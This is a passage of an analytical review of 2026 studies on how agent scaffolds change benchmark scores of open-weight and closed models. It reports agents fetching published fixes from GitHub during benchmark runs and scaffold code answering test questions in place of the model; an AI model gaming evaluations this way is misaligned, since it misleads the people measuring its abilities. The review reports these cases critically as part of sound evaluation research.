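Agents had web access in early runs, and Liu and Han searched the records of those runs. They found that in 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, or 71%, the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub. The Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups may have covered tasks of different difficulty, so the 25-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of how much looking up the answer helped. But a comparison based on these runs would have made the open-weight models look closer to Claude than they were. Liu and Han discarded the runs and blocked access at the network level instead of relying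 on the prompt.

### Studies that found large differences

Other studies report differences several times larger. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 350 software repairs in eight programming languages and tests general-purpose agents on them, including OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Code called an adapter connects each scaffold to the benchmark. In OpenClaw, the open-weight GLM 5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

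With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a diff, a text format that lists the altered lines with their positions and some surrounding code. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a diff unusable, and the grading software could not apply 69% of the model's diffs. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software generated the diff, which reduced the share that could not be applied to below 1.5%.

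Of the roughly 108 handwritten diffs that applied, 67 fixed the problem, or about 62%. GLM 5.1 was evidently much better at repairing software than 19% suggests, though the diffs that applied may have been for easier tasks. The experiment mainly shows the effect of a scaffold submitting work in a form the grader can't read. The format may not account for all 54 points, because the minimal adapter also lacked the full version's instructions and workspace preparation.

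Scores still differ widely between scaffolds even when each has a full adapter. Zheng and colleagues compared five scaffolds on two models. GLM 5.1 scored 73.4%, 71.1% and 70.3% in three scaffolds and 63.1% and 60.9% in the other two. Qwen 3.6-flash, a cheaper model accessed through a provider's API, ranged from 38.6% to 66.0%, a spread of 27.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is very unlikely to produce a spread that large.

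Zheng and colleagues also found that some task environments leaked the fix because they still contained later versions of the repository. After they removed these versions from 300 tasks, a closed model this time had the largest drop among the nine models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84.7% to 76.7% on those tasks.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) goes beyond coding to office documents, data analysis and system administration. The current version runs ten models in seven scaffolds on 300 tasks, once per combination, and gives partial credit for each part of the work that passes a check. On the 274 general tasks, the scores of nine models vary by 5.0 to 9.5 points across the scaffolds, while Qwen3.8-27B's score varies by 39.2. These results replace the first version's 23.8-point spread in average scores across six scaffolds (52.4 to 76.2), which came from 106 tasks and a different scoring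 method.

The table gives the scores of four models. GPT-5.6 Sol is closed and the others are open-weight.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 58.9 | 62.4 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 59.3 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 52.7 | 25.9 |
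| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 52.2 | 34.3 |

In OpenCode, GLM-5.3 scores less than a point below GPT-5.6 Sol, so a large open-weight model needs little help from its scaffold to nearly match a closed model on this kind of work. Even the best score of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B is slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest.

The ranking of scaffolds changed substantially between the two versions of the paper. Nanobot had the highest average of the six scaffolds in the first version, but in the second it scores worst with six of the ten models. OpenClaw was last in the first version and has the best score with GPT-5.6 Sol in the second. The cause is unclear because the tasks, models, scoring and software versions all changed, but the ranking is too unstable to be a good guide to choosing a scaffold.

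The remaining 26 tasks involve images and show wider spreads. The open-weight Kimi K3, for example, ranges from 28.1 to 72.7. With so few tasks and only one run each, much of that spread could be noise.

### Published scores and open scaffolds

Developers usually test a new model in their own scaffold, and the scores often fall when others use a different one. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) compares developers' published scores on SWE-bench Verified with those on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which come from an open scaffold. Mistral's open-weight Devstral Small 2 has a published score of 68% and a leaderboard score of 56.4%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% and a leaderboard score of 26%.

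The leaderboard's records show one reason for the second gap. gpt-oss-120b tried to edit files by calling a tool named apply_patch 860 times, but the scaffold didn't have that tool. The model apparently made these calls because OpenAI had trained it with apply_patch.

To find out which other tools the model would call by default, Mavrin prompted the smaller gpt-oss-20b without defining any and recorded its attempted calls. The model named more than 170 tools when asked to list them, but it called only a few. Mavrin built a scaffold with a command shell and tools for listing, searching, reading and patching files. The scaffold used the message format from the model's training instead of converting to the more common one. The model used the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved their definitions from the part of the prompt that OpenAI's documentation recommends to the system message, which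 comes first.

In this scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% with high reasoning effort and 53.3% with medium effort, close to the published 60.7% and 53.2%. So other people can reproduce the published results, at least for the smaller model. But two things weaken the conclusion that the scaffold accounts for the whole shortfall. First, Mavrin did not run gpt-oss-120b in the new scaffold, and the leaderboard has no score for gpt-oss-20b in the old one. Second, at high effort, Mavrin restarted attempts that overflowed the context window until the model gave a final answer, which is more generous than allowing a single attempt.

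The repaired scaffold brings the model back to the level its developer had already claimed, so better scaffolding yields a large gain over the 26% result but none over the published score.

### Does a bad fit explain the large differences?

These studies may be compatible if a scaffold that fits a model badly lowers its score a lot, while scaffolds that suit the model produce similar scores. This explanation would be circular if a low score were the only sign of a bad fit. If it is right, most of a model's scores should also lie close together, with a few far below them, and each low score should have a specific fault behind it and recover when that fault is fixed.

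Yao and colleagues' results fit the first prediction well. Gemma-4-31B's scores in five scaffolds are within one point of each other, and its scores in the other two, Goose and Nanobot, are about six points lower. Qwen3.8-27B also scores lowest in Goose and Nanobot, and scores between 58 and 65 in the other five. Excluding Nanobot, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores span only about three points.

In 261 attempts that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen3.8-27B called unavailable tools in Goose 69 times, and all but one of the calls were requests to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so models have to use the shell, as other models did. OpenCode has such a tool, and the model made no such calls there. The calls in Goose affected only 33 tasks. Even if every one of those tasks had dropped from full marks to zero, that would explain only 13 points of the 39-point difference in average score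 between the two scaffolds. On some other tasks, the model in Goose made the main decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

Nanobot had a different fault when running the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 38 of 237 inspected attempts, it shortened the conversation so early that it replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had received the output.

The full adapter restored GLM 5.1's score and Mavrin's tools brought gpt-oss-20b to its published level, although each repair changed several things at once. Raising the response limit for Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode gave a weaker result, but it has some indirect support. OpenCode is the worst of three scaffolds for this model in Liu and Han's coding tests and the best of seven in Yao and colleagues' general tasks, where every model had the highest response limit it supports. The tasks also differ, so the limit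 may not fully explain the difference in ranking.

The same scaffold can also suit one model and fail another. The closed GPT-5.6 Terra gets its best score with Goose, while Qwen3.8-27B gets its worst. The leaderboard's scaffold for gpt-oss-120b was mini-SWE-agent, which performed competitively with all seven of Liu and Han's models. Liu and Han also cite work in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Training with a particular set of tools can therefore make a model depend on them.

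The explanation does not account for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 14-point advantage in OpenCode on hard tasks, or for the spread of nearly 8 points among Qwen 3.6-flash's three best scaffolds in Zheng and colleagues' tests. It accounts best for the differences of 30 points or more, where the scaffold prevented the model from doing work it could do in other scaffolds. Fixing such a fault can make an open-weight model look much better, but a user whose scaffold already works has no reason to expect a similar gain from switching.

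### Running a model on limited hardware

Most of these experiments gave the model a large context window, which may not fit in the memory of a single consumer graphics card. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory. Mavrin points out that this is enough to load the parameters, but that a coding agent also needs room for a conversation of 128,000 tokens or more, and for the intermediate results that the software stores so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. Shrinking the window is one way to save memory.

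*Same Model, Different Harness*, an August 2026 study by Sydney Lewis, found that trimming old tool output from the conversation helped greatly in a context window of 20,480 tokens but little in a wide one. According to Liu and Han's summary, a package of such measures nearly doubled a small model's score in the narrow window.

Their own results fit the second half of that finding. Qwen3.8-27B had a context window of about 131,000 tokens, and in mini-SWE-agent, which never trims the context, 11 of the 45 attempts in one run on the hard tasks overflowed it. The model solved only three of those 11 tasks in at least one of the other scaffolds. Solving all three would have added 6.7 points, and the same calculation for the easier tasks gives 1.3 points.

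Differences between scaffolds that hardly matter in a large context window could become decisive in a small one. In Liu and Han's measurements with GLM-5.3-Flash, the instructions and tool definitions sent with every call take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. In a 20,480-token window, Claude Code would leave roughly 3,300 tokens for the model's work after a bug description of about 550 tokens. That is enough for ten tool results, at an average of about 320 tokens each, and nothing else.

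The lightest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, would also run out of room. Its conversation grew by about 650 tokens per step, so it would fill the remaining 19,000 tokens after about 30 steps, and the average attempt on the hard tasks took 80. A machine with little memory therefore needs a scaffold that has short instructions and also trims the conversation, and none of the three does both as shipped. These are extrapolations from one model, but they suggest that the 5-point bounds don't apply to small machines.

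An owner who can run the same benchmark as the developer can check their setup against the published score. If their score is 30 points lower, that is a reason to look for unavailable tools, cut-off responses or a conversation that no longer fits in the context window. If it is close to the published score, trying more scaffolds is unlikely to change it much. Even with a well-chosen scaffold, a small model would still be far behind on hard repairs. Qwen3.8-27B, with its wide context window, solved 20 of the 45 tasks in its best run, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 in its worst.

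## Optimised scaffolds against larger models

Most of the scaffolds compared so far are general-purpose tools. Users can also tune a scaffold for one model and one kind of work, and in 2026 coding agents became good enough to do the tuning. Some small models have outperformed much larger ones after such tuning, which would matter a great deal to anyone limited to an open-weight model on modest hardware.

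### How an agent improves a scaffold

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe one such search. The model that does the tasks stays fixed, and a coding agent called the proposer rewrites the software around it. Their proposer was the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. The search has five steps:

1. The system runs a few existing scaffolds on a set of search tasks. It saves each scaffold's code, scores and trajectories in a folder.
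2. The proposer looks through the folder with ordinary file-search commands, forms a theory of why attempts failed, and writes one or more new scaffolds.
3. The system checks that each new scaffold runs, tests it on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. A typical search takes 20 rounds and tests about 60 scaffolds.
5. The researchers pick a scaffold by its score on the search tasks, or on separate validation tasks, and measure it on tasks that the proposer has never seen.

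Earlier methods gave the proposer only scores or short summaries. Lee and colleagues compared these inputs with full trajectories on text classification, using the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The best scaffold reached 41.3% on the search tasks when the proposer received code and scores, 38.7% when it also received summaries, and 56.7% when it had access to the full trajectories.

One logged search on Terminal-Bench 2.0 started from Terminus-KIRA, an open scaffold that scored 64.4%. The first two revisions each combined bug fixes with new cleanup instructions, and scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer attributed the drop to the instructions, which had led the agent to delete things it still needed. It then tried the fixes alone, and the score rose to 63.3%. Three more attempts to repair the control loop also failed. The best version of the run came in the seventh round, when the proposer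 left the loop alone and added a single shell command at the start. The command lists the machine's files, programming languages and package managers in the prompt.

On all 89 tasks, the final scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the small closed model Claude Haiku 4.5, the final scaffold scored 37.6% and Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7%.

A proposer's explanation of a gain is only a hypothesis until someone removes the change and measures again. For example, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tests a scaffold designed around six checks that stop the model from declaring unfinished work done, using open-weight models small enough for one graphics card. The scaffold outperformed its rivals, but switching off all six checks made no detectable difference.

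Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so the proposer may have tuned the scaffold to those tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used separate tasks. They ran a related method for five rounds on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten others to choose a scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three closed models was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test with 34 tasks could miss a gain of a few points, but the result doesn't support a large one. *SoL-Pi* (2026), where the search aimed to save tokens, offers preliminary evidence of improvements that did hold up on new tasks.

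In Wang and colleagues' experiments, extra attempts worked better than scaffold search for the same effort. Without access to the hidden tests, making five attempts and letting the model choose among them raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of scaffold search lowered it to 67.4%. The comparison slightly understates the value of search, because extra attempts cost money on every new task, while a good scaffold can be reused at no extra cost. However, the scaffold found in these experiments did not work on new tasks, so it did not offer that advantage.

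### A small model against one six times its size

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Lee and colleagues' method to compare a small open-weight model in an optimised scaffold with a larger one in an ordinary scaffold. Their proposer was the closed model Claude Opus 5.

They began with three prediction tasks that involve no agentic work: naming a disease from its symptoms (Symptom2Disease), naming the criminal charges in a case (LawBench) and naming the chemicals needed to make a molecule (USPTO). The ordinary scaffold fills the prompt with labelled examples, drawn afresh for each attempt. The optimised one retrieves examples relevant to the case and chooses between several prompt templates. These are the results on LawBench's 100 test cases:

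| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary | 18.9% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b, optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ordinary | 28.0% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b, optimised | 38.7% | 59% |

With one attempt per case, the optimised small model leads the larger model in its ordinary scaffold by 16.05 points. The lead is gone by 11 attempts, and after 64 the small model trails by 4 points.

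The comparison is unequal, because only the small model has an optimised scaffold. When Kim and colleagues also optimised one for gpt-oss-120b, the small model's lead in a single attempt shrank to about 5 points, so about two thirds of the original lead came from unequal treatment. That the smaller model still leads is striking, but with 100 cases and one search per model, the remaining lead could be luck. The lead also doesn't extend to the other two tasks. In one attempt, the optimised gpt-oss-20b scores 84.7% on Symptom2Disease, against 85.1% for the larger model in its ordinary scaffold, and 9.6% against 16.9% on USPTO.

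Most of the gain on LawBench comes from cases the small model already solved some of the time. In the ordinary scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. In the optimised scaffold, it solved 49 of those 53 and seven new ones. The 49 cases account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points it gained at pass@1.

Coverage on this benchmark depends partly on how much a scaffold varies its prompts, so the result at 64 attempts needs some caution. Kim and colleagues ran these models at temperature 0, which removes the usual randomness in picking tokens, so attempts differed largely because the scaffold changed the examples in the prompt. When they stopped the optimised scaffold from rebuilding its store of examples for each attempt, pass@1 barely changed but pass@64 fell from 56% to 53%. The ordinary scaffold draws new examples for each attempt, which may give it an advantage in coverage.

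### When a better query makes the answer reachable

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The scaffold runs a keyword search, has the model write a follow-up query, searches again and prompts it for an answer. Kim and colleagues compared the open-weight Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B on 300 questions, running each question 128 times.

One question depends on the article about George Litto, a film producer. In the ordinary scaffold, the follow-up query restated the question, so the second search found the article in none of the 128 attempts, and the model reported that the passages didn't mention who produced the film *Blow Out*. The optimised scaffold searched for the linking name identified in the first round. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

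Qwen3-8B could answer the question once it had the article, so its near-zero chance of success came from the combination of model and scaffold. The theory of coverage would suggest a blind spot in the model itself, since all 128 attempts failed. Further attempts with the same query would not have improved its chances. Prediction tasks leave less room to improve results by supplying missing information, because the model already has the whole case.

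This may be why optimised scaffolds did better on HotpotQA. Kim and colleagues selected two scaffolds for Qwen3-8B from separate searches. Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B in a single attempt with either scaffold, and with one of them it still led at 128 attempts. With an optimised scaffold, gpt-oss-20b solved 89.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 85.3% for gpt-oss-120b. In both comparisons the larger model used the ordinary scaffold, which presumably produced some of the same useless follow-up queries.

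Scoring can distort this kind of comparison too. HotpotQA normally requires an exact match with the reference answer, and Qwen3-32B often replied in whole sentences. For example, "Marcy Playground was formed first" counted as wrong because the reference was "Marcy Playground". The 32B model scored lower than the 8B one under exact matching, and a scaffold could have gained many points just by prompting the model for short answers. Kim and colleagues instead accepted any reply that contained the reference answer and that a language model judged correct.

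On the questions that HotpotQA labels as hard, neither optimised scaffold put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-32B at any number of attempts. After 128 attempts, the smaller model solved 70.7% of them in the ordinary scaffold and 70.7% to 73.2% in the optimised ones, while the larger model solved 78.0%. Kim and colleagues then repeated the scaffold search with more hard questions included. This raised the smaller model's pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%.

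These percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions. If so, the remaining difference in coverage is two questions. All 40 scaffolds from one search stayed below the larger model on this set, but all were tested on the same few questions, so they add little independent evidence. The result is stronger evidence that the search failed to widen coverage on hard questions than that a larger model reliably does.

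In AppWorld, the most agentic of the benchmarks, the model writes Python code to operate simulated applications and can take up to 50 steps. Here, setting gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer was a stronger alternative to optimising its scaffold than switching to a larger model. On the hard tasks, optimised scaffolds raised coverage at medium reasoning effort from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. High effort in the ordinary scaffold also reached 92.1%, and no selected scaffold beat it at any number of attempts.

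### When the scaffold answers for the model

A search can also find tricks that work only on the benchmark it used. A case in LawBench may involve several charges, so the optimised scaffold has a template that lets the model give several labels. It uses this template whenever a dataset has at least 30 labels with short names. Banking77, a collection of requests from bank customers, meets that condition but allows only one label per request. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model gave two labels, one of them right, and the answer counted as wrong. After 64 attempts, coverage on Banking77 was 11.3 points lower than with the ordinary scaffold. Lee and colleagues had more success when they moved an optimised scaffold to nine new classification datasets. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 69.6% for a prompt with 32 examples, though it also did worse than that prompt on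 Banking77.

The question of shortcuts matters more in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones. The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, a small closed model. The tasks were 3,900 multiple-choice questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, which test whether a model can work out what the characters in a story know, believe or want. The strong models could see 195 of the questions with their answers.

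Over 57 runs with various builders, GPT-5.4-mini's average rose from 48.8% to 76.3%, and the best run reached 91.2%. The larger closed model GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

The starting score is suspiciously low. Two of the four benchmarks, BigToM and MMToM-QA, offer two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% on BigToM and 41.2% on MMToM-QA. The cause was probably more specific than poor reasoning, such as a consistent misreading or replies that the grading software couldn't parse. Every scaffold enforced an answer format, so the experiment can't show how much the score would have recovered from that change alone.

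The scaffolds also answered many questions without calling the model. For 18 runs, Qian and colleagues could trace which method produced each answer. In one of them, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question and scored 87.9%, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed nothing to that score. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of questions that code answered (a correlation of 0.72), although one scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% with code answering less than half.

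BigToM has the clearest shortcut, because its questions often reveal whether a character saw a change happen, and a simple rule can turn that into the answer. The average scaffold scored about 94% on BigToM, which accounts for roughly 40% of the overall gain. Without BigToM, the average still rises from 48.3% to about 70.5%, so this shortcut can't explain the whole gain. Code also answered between a third and a half of the questions on the other three benchmarks. On Hi-ToM, it typically did so by tracking each character's beliefs, which is a legitimate method but needs stories regular enough for a program to parse. The hidden questions came from the same four benchmarks as the visible ones, so the test doesn't show whether these programs would work on stories told differently.

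Qian and colleagues reject the word "cheating" because they consider finding exploitable structure from a small sample part of the ability they want to measure. That is a fair defence if the scores are meant to measure the builder. But they aren't evidence that the weak model can now do what a stronger one does. Someone with thousands of near-identical questions may not care whether a model or a program answers them, but nobody can write the answer to an unfamiliar software bug into a scaffold in advance.

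The model that builds a scaffold doesn't have to be stronger than the one that runs in it. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% in scaffolds it built for itself, though it made no real progress on MuMA-ToM, the benchmark where code helped least. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), the closed model Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote code that blocks illegal moves in 145 text-based games, and with this filter it outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. For 16 one-player games, Flash wrote programs that play without any model, and these earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.2.

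### Giving the stronger model the same help

Two experiments on closed models come close to treating the weaker and stronger model equally, but they had opposite results. Qian and colleagues had the same five builders write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and for the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 48.8% to 75.0% and Gemini-3.5-flash from 76.1% to 87.1%, so the gap fell from 27 points to 12. The gap narrowed partly because Gemini-3.5-flash had little left to gain on some of the benchmarks, and because the underlying model no longer matters wherever code supplies the answer.

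Wang and colleagues let models rewrite their own memory, tools and instructions while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both scores improved by about 80%, which widened the gap between them from 22 points to 39.

One likely reason for the difference is who built the scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3 each model built its own, and the stronger player also built the better scaffold, whereas in Qian and colleagues' experiment the same engineers built for both target models. The owner of an open-weight model can similarly avoid relying on that model's engineering ability by using a strong closed model to write the scaffold, as Kim and colleagues did with Claude Opus 5. The closed model's developer could notice or refuse that work while it is under way, but cannot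 control the finished scaffold, which is ordinary code that runs anywhere.

### Does wider reach matter if success is more reliable?

Kim and colleagues distinguish elicitation, where a model succeeds more often on tasks it already solves sometimes, from expansion, where it solves tasks it never solved before. They care about expansion mainly because self-improving systems learn from their own successes and can build on even a rare success on a new kind of task.

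For most users, though, reliability may be all that matters. On LawBench cases, one attempt in the optimised scaffold is right 44.0% of the time, while eight attempts in the ordinary scaffold include at least one right answer 42.2% of the time. A user with eight different predictions of the charges usually cannot tell which is right, so the larger model's four-point advantage after 64 attempts does not help that user.

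For misuse where each attempt is easy to check reliably, coverage on hard tasks is more informative than reliability. Someone trying to break into a computer system, for example, can try each candidate attack and see whether it works. A more reliable scaffold reduces the number of attempts needed, but an attacker with a downloaded model can make many attempts anyway. Greater reliability also doesn't help against a target that no attempt breaches. There is only limited evidence that optimised scaffolds increase coverage on hard tasks.

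The distinction between reliability and reach also depends on the threshold chosen. A case that a model solves once in 64 attempts counts as already within its reach, but a scaffold that raises the rate to one in two in practice gives its user a new ability. On long tasks, where errors accumulate, making each step more reliable can bring the whole task within reach. This may partly explain why optimised scaffolds increased coverage of hard tasks by 6 to 10 points on AppWorld, with its 50 steps, but by no more than 2.4 points on HotpotQA, which allows two searches.

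## Whether scaffold gains carry over from one model to another

Anyone can take a scaffold built for a closed model and run it with an open-weight model. If the gains carry over, users of open-weight models benefit from work done for much stronger ones. But the gap between the two models narrows only if the weaker one gains more.

### Moving a tuned scaffold to other models

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoHarness*, tuned a scaffold on the closed model GPT-5.3-Codex and then ran it unchanged with six other models. Over ten rounds of search on about 70 Terminal-Bench tasks, their system stored a diagnosis of each attempt, along with general lessons from repeated failures. Given a new task, it looks up similar past tasks and adjusts the prompt, tools and workflow before the attempt starts. It doesn't see the hidden tests. These are the success rates on 18 tasks kept out of the search:

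| Model | Before | Tuned scaffold | Gain in points | Deficit to GPT-5.3-Codex, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (closed) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 | 11.1, 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 | 19.2, 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 | 22.2, 26.8 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 | 22.2, 7.3 |
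| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (open-weight) | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 | 27.8, 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 | 38.9, 36.2 |

Every model gained from the tuned scaffold, but only GLM-5 got much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex, cutting its deficit from 22.2 points to 7.3. Qwen3.5 stayed 27.8 points behind because it and GPT-5.3-Codex gained equally. If only GLM-5 used the tuned scaffold, it would lead GPT-5.3-Codex by about a point.

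Each of the 18 tasks counts for 5.6 points, so GLM-5's gain comes to about four tasks and Qwen3.5's to one and a half. The scores are averages over repeated runs, but Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. All six models that received the transferred scaffold improved, which is unlikely to be pure luck, but all six gains were measured on the same 18 tasks. The five models other than GLM-5 gained 7.4 points on average, slightly less than the model the scaffold was tuned for.

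The stored lessons also come from GPT-5.3-Codex's own attempts at tasks from the same benchmark. A weaker model may therefore benefit from hints that a stronger one worked out, and those hints would help less on unfamiliar tasks. Huang and colleagues tested the scaffold on other benchmarks, again with GPT-5.3-Codex. On SWE-bench Pro the score rose from 70.6% to 76.5%, but those figures match a rise from 12 to 13 successful tasks out of 17.

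A larger test comes from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their search started from a scaffold whose only tool was a command shell. After ten rounds on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it had raised the score of the closed model GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then ran the final scaffold, without further tuning, on models from three other developers:

- The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%.
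- The closed Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 56.2% to 62.5%.
- A preview of the small closed model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 36.5% to 41.6%.

Only DeepSeek gained more than GPT-5.4 did. Its deficit shrank from 18.0 points to 15.2, and the other two fell slightly further behind.

This comparison favours GPT-5.4, because the search tuned the step and time limits for that model at high reasoning effort. At medium and extra-high effort, where the search had not tuned the scaffold, GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points each time, and DeepSeek closed almost 8 points of the gap. But at extra-high effort more attempts ran past the one-hour limit and counted as failures, so the scaffold can probably add more than 2.3 points to GPT-5.4's score.

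The search and the transfer tests also used the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the search, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500, and used 12% fewer tokens. A two-task gain is weak support for Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the scaffold contains general engineering experience, and some of what carried over to the other models may be knowledge of Terminal-Bench. But the gain may also be small because better scaffolds can add little on SWE-bench, where a plain command shell did about as well as more elaborate scaffolds in Liu and Han's tests.

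### From a small model to a larger one

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines transfer from a small open-weight model to larger ones. In the system of the same name, a coding agent rewrites its own source code. To tell recurring faults from chance failures, the agent compares pairs of trajectories, either from one version of itself on two tasks or from two versions on the same task. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model, this raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%.

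With the same code, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. V4-Pro's gain of 18 tasks is far more than chance would produce, but its starting score is suspiciously low. In the original scaffold, it scored below V4-Flash and 23 points below a much smaller Qwen model. In Liu and Han's tests on hard tasks, by contrast, V4-Flash beat the same Qwen model in all three scaffolds. The original scaffold probably suited the DeepSeek models badly, so much of V4-Pro's 30-point gain seems to come from fixing that mismatch. Even after the gain, V4-Pro scored about three points below Qwen.

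Still, a search with a small model found changes that a larger one needed, so someone with modest hardware could run the search on a small model and use the result on a bigger one later. The experiment included no closed model, however, so it can't show whether the gap to closed models narrows.

Liu and colleagues also have better evidence than the other two studies that a scaffold can help on new kinds of task. They ran a second search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and tried the resulting scaffold on subsets of two other benchmarks, still with the small Qwen model. It raised the model's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. A scaffold from an earlier search method, given the same budget, lowered the score by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and raised it by 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. How well a scaffold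 carries over therefore depends partly on the search that produced it, though each method was run only once, so it is unclear how consistent the difference is.

All three studies compare the transferred scaffold with the starting one. Comparing the transferred scaffold with one tuned for the receiving model would also show how much of the possible gain carried over.

### Whether weaker models gain more

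The best support for the idea that weaker models gain more comes from Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*. Each question comes with 100,000 tokens or more of documents, code or notes. A model can read everything in one prompt and answer directly, or work through the material with a scaffold's tools. The table shows average accuracy over four kinds of question:

| Model | Direct answer | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
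|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 10.0% | 25.0% | 11.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 9.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 0.0% | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

GLM-5.3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by 50.5 points when both answer directly and by 25.5 when both use mini-SWE-agent. The same change cuts Qwen3.8-27B's gap to GPT-5.6 Sol from 60 points to 35. In OpenCode, Qwen trails by only two points, but much of that narrowing comes from GPT-5.6 Sol scoring almost 20 points lower there.

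Results on individual question types suggest that the weaker models gained from being able to search. One type gives the model 320 shuffled records of past computations and asks it to trace a chain of eight, where each result determines which record to look for next. Qwen never got this right by reading, but it succeeded 92% of the time in OpenCode, where it could search for a particular value. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 94% to 96%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 94 points to 4.

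Another kind of question requires finding every pair of programs, among 200, that always produce the same output. Qwen scored zero in every scaffold and GLM-5.3 never exceeded 4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44% directly and 52% in its best scaffold. Search tools did little for the open-weight models on this task, perhaps because the collection contains many near-copies that behave slightly differently, and the model still has to tell them apart. Kimi K2.6 gained almost nothing on any kind of question, so a low starting score does not guarantee a large gain.

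The experiment's design enlarges the weak models' gains. Its baseline is a model without tools, so it measures the value of having a scaffold at all, whereas most comparisons so far replaced one working scaffold with another. Answers also had to be exactly right. In one task the model must name all 15 notes that contradict the rest, and finding 14 scores zero, so a model can nearly succeed and still score 0%.

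The models didn't have equal dollar budgets, either. At list prices, Qwen cost $7.06 per question in OpenCode, compared with $0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent.

### A prediction registered in advance

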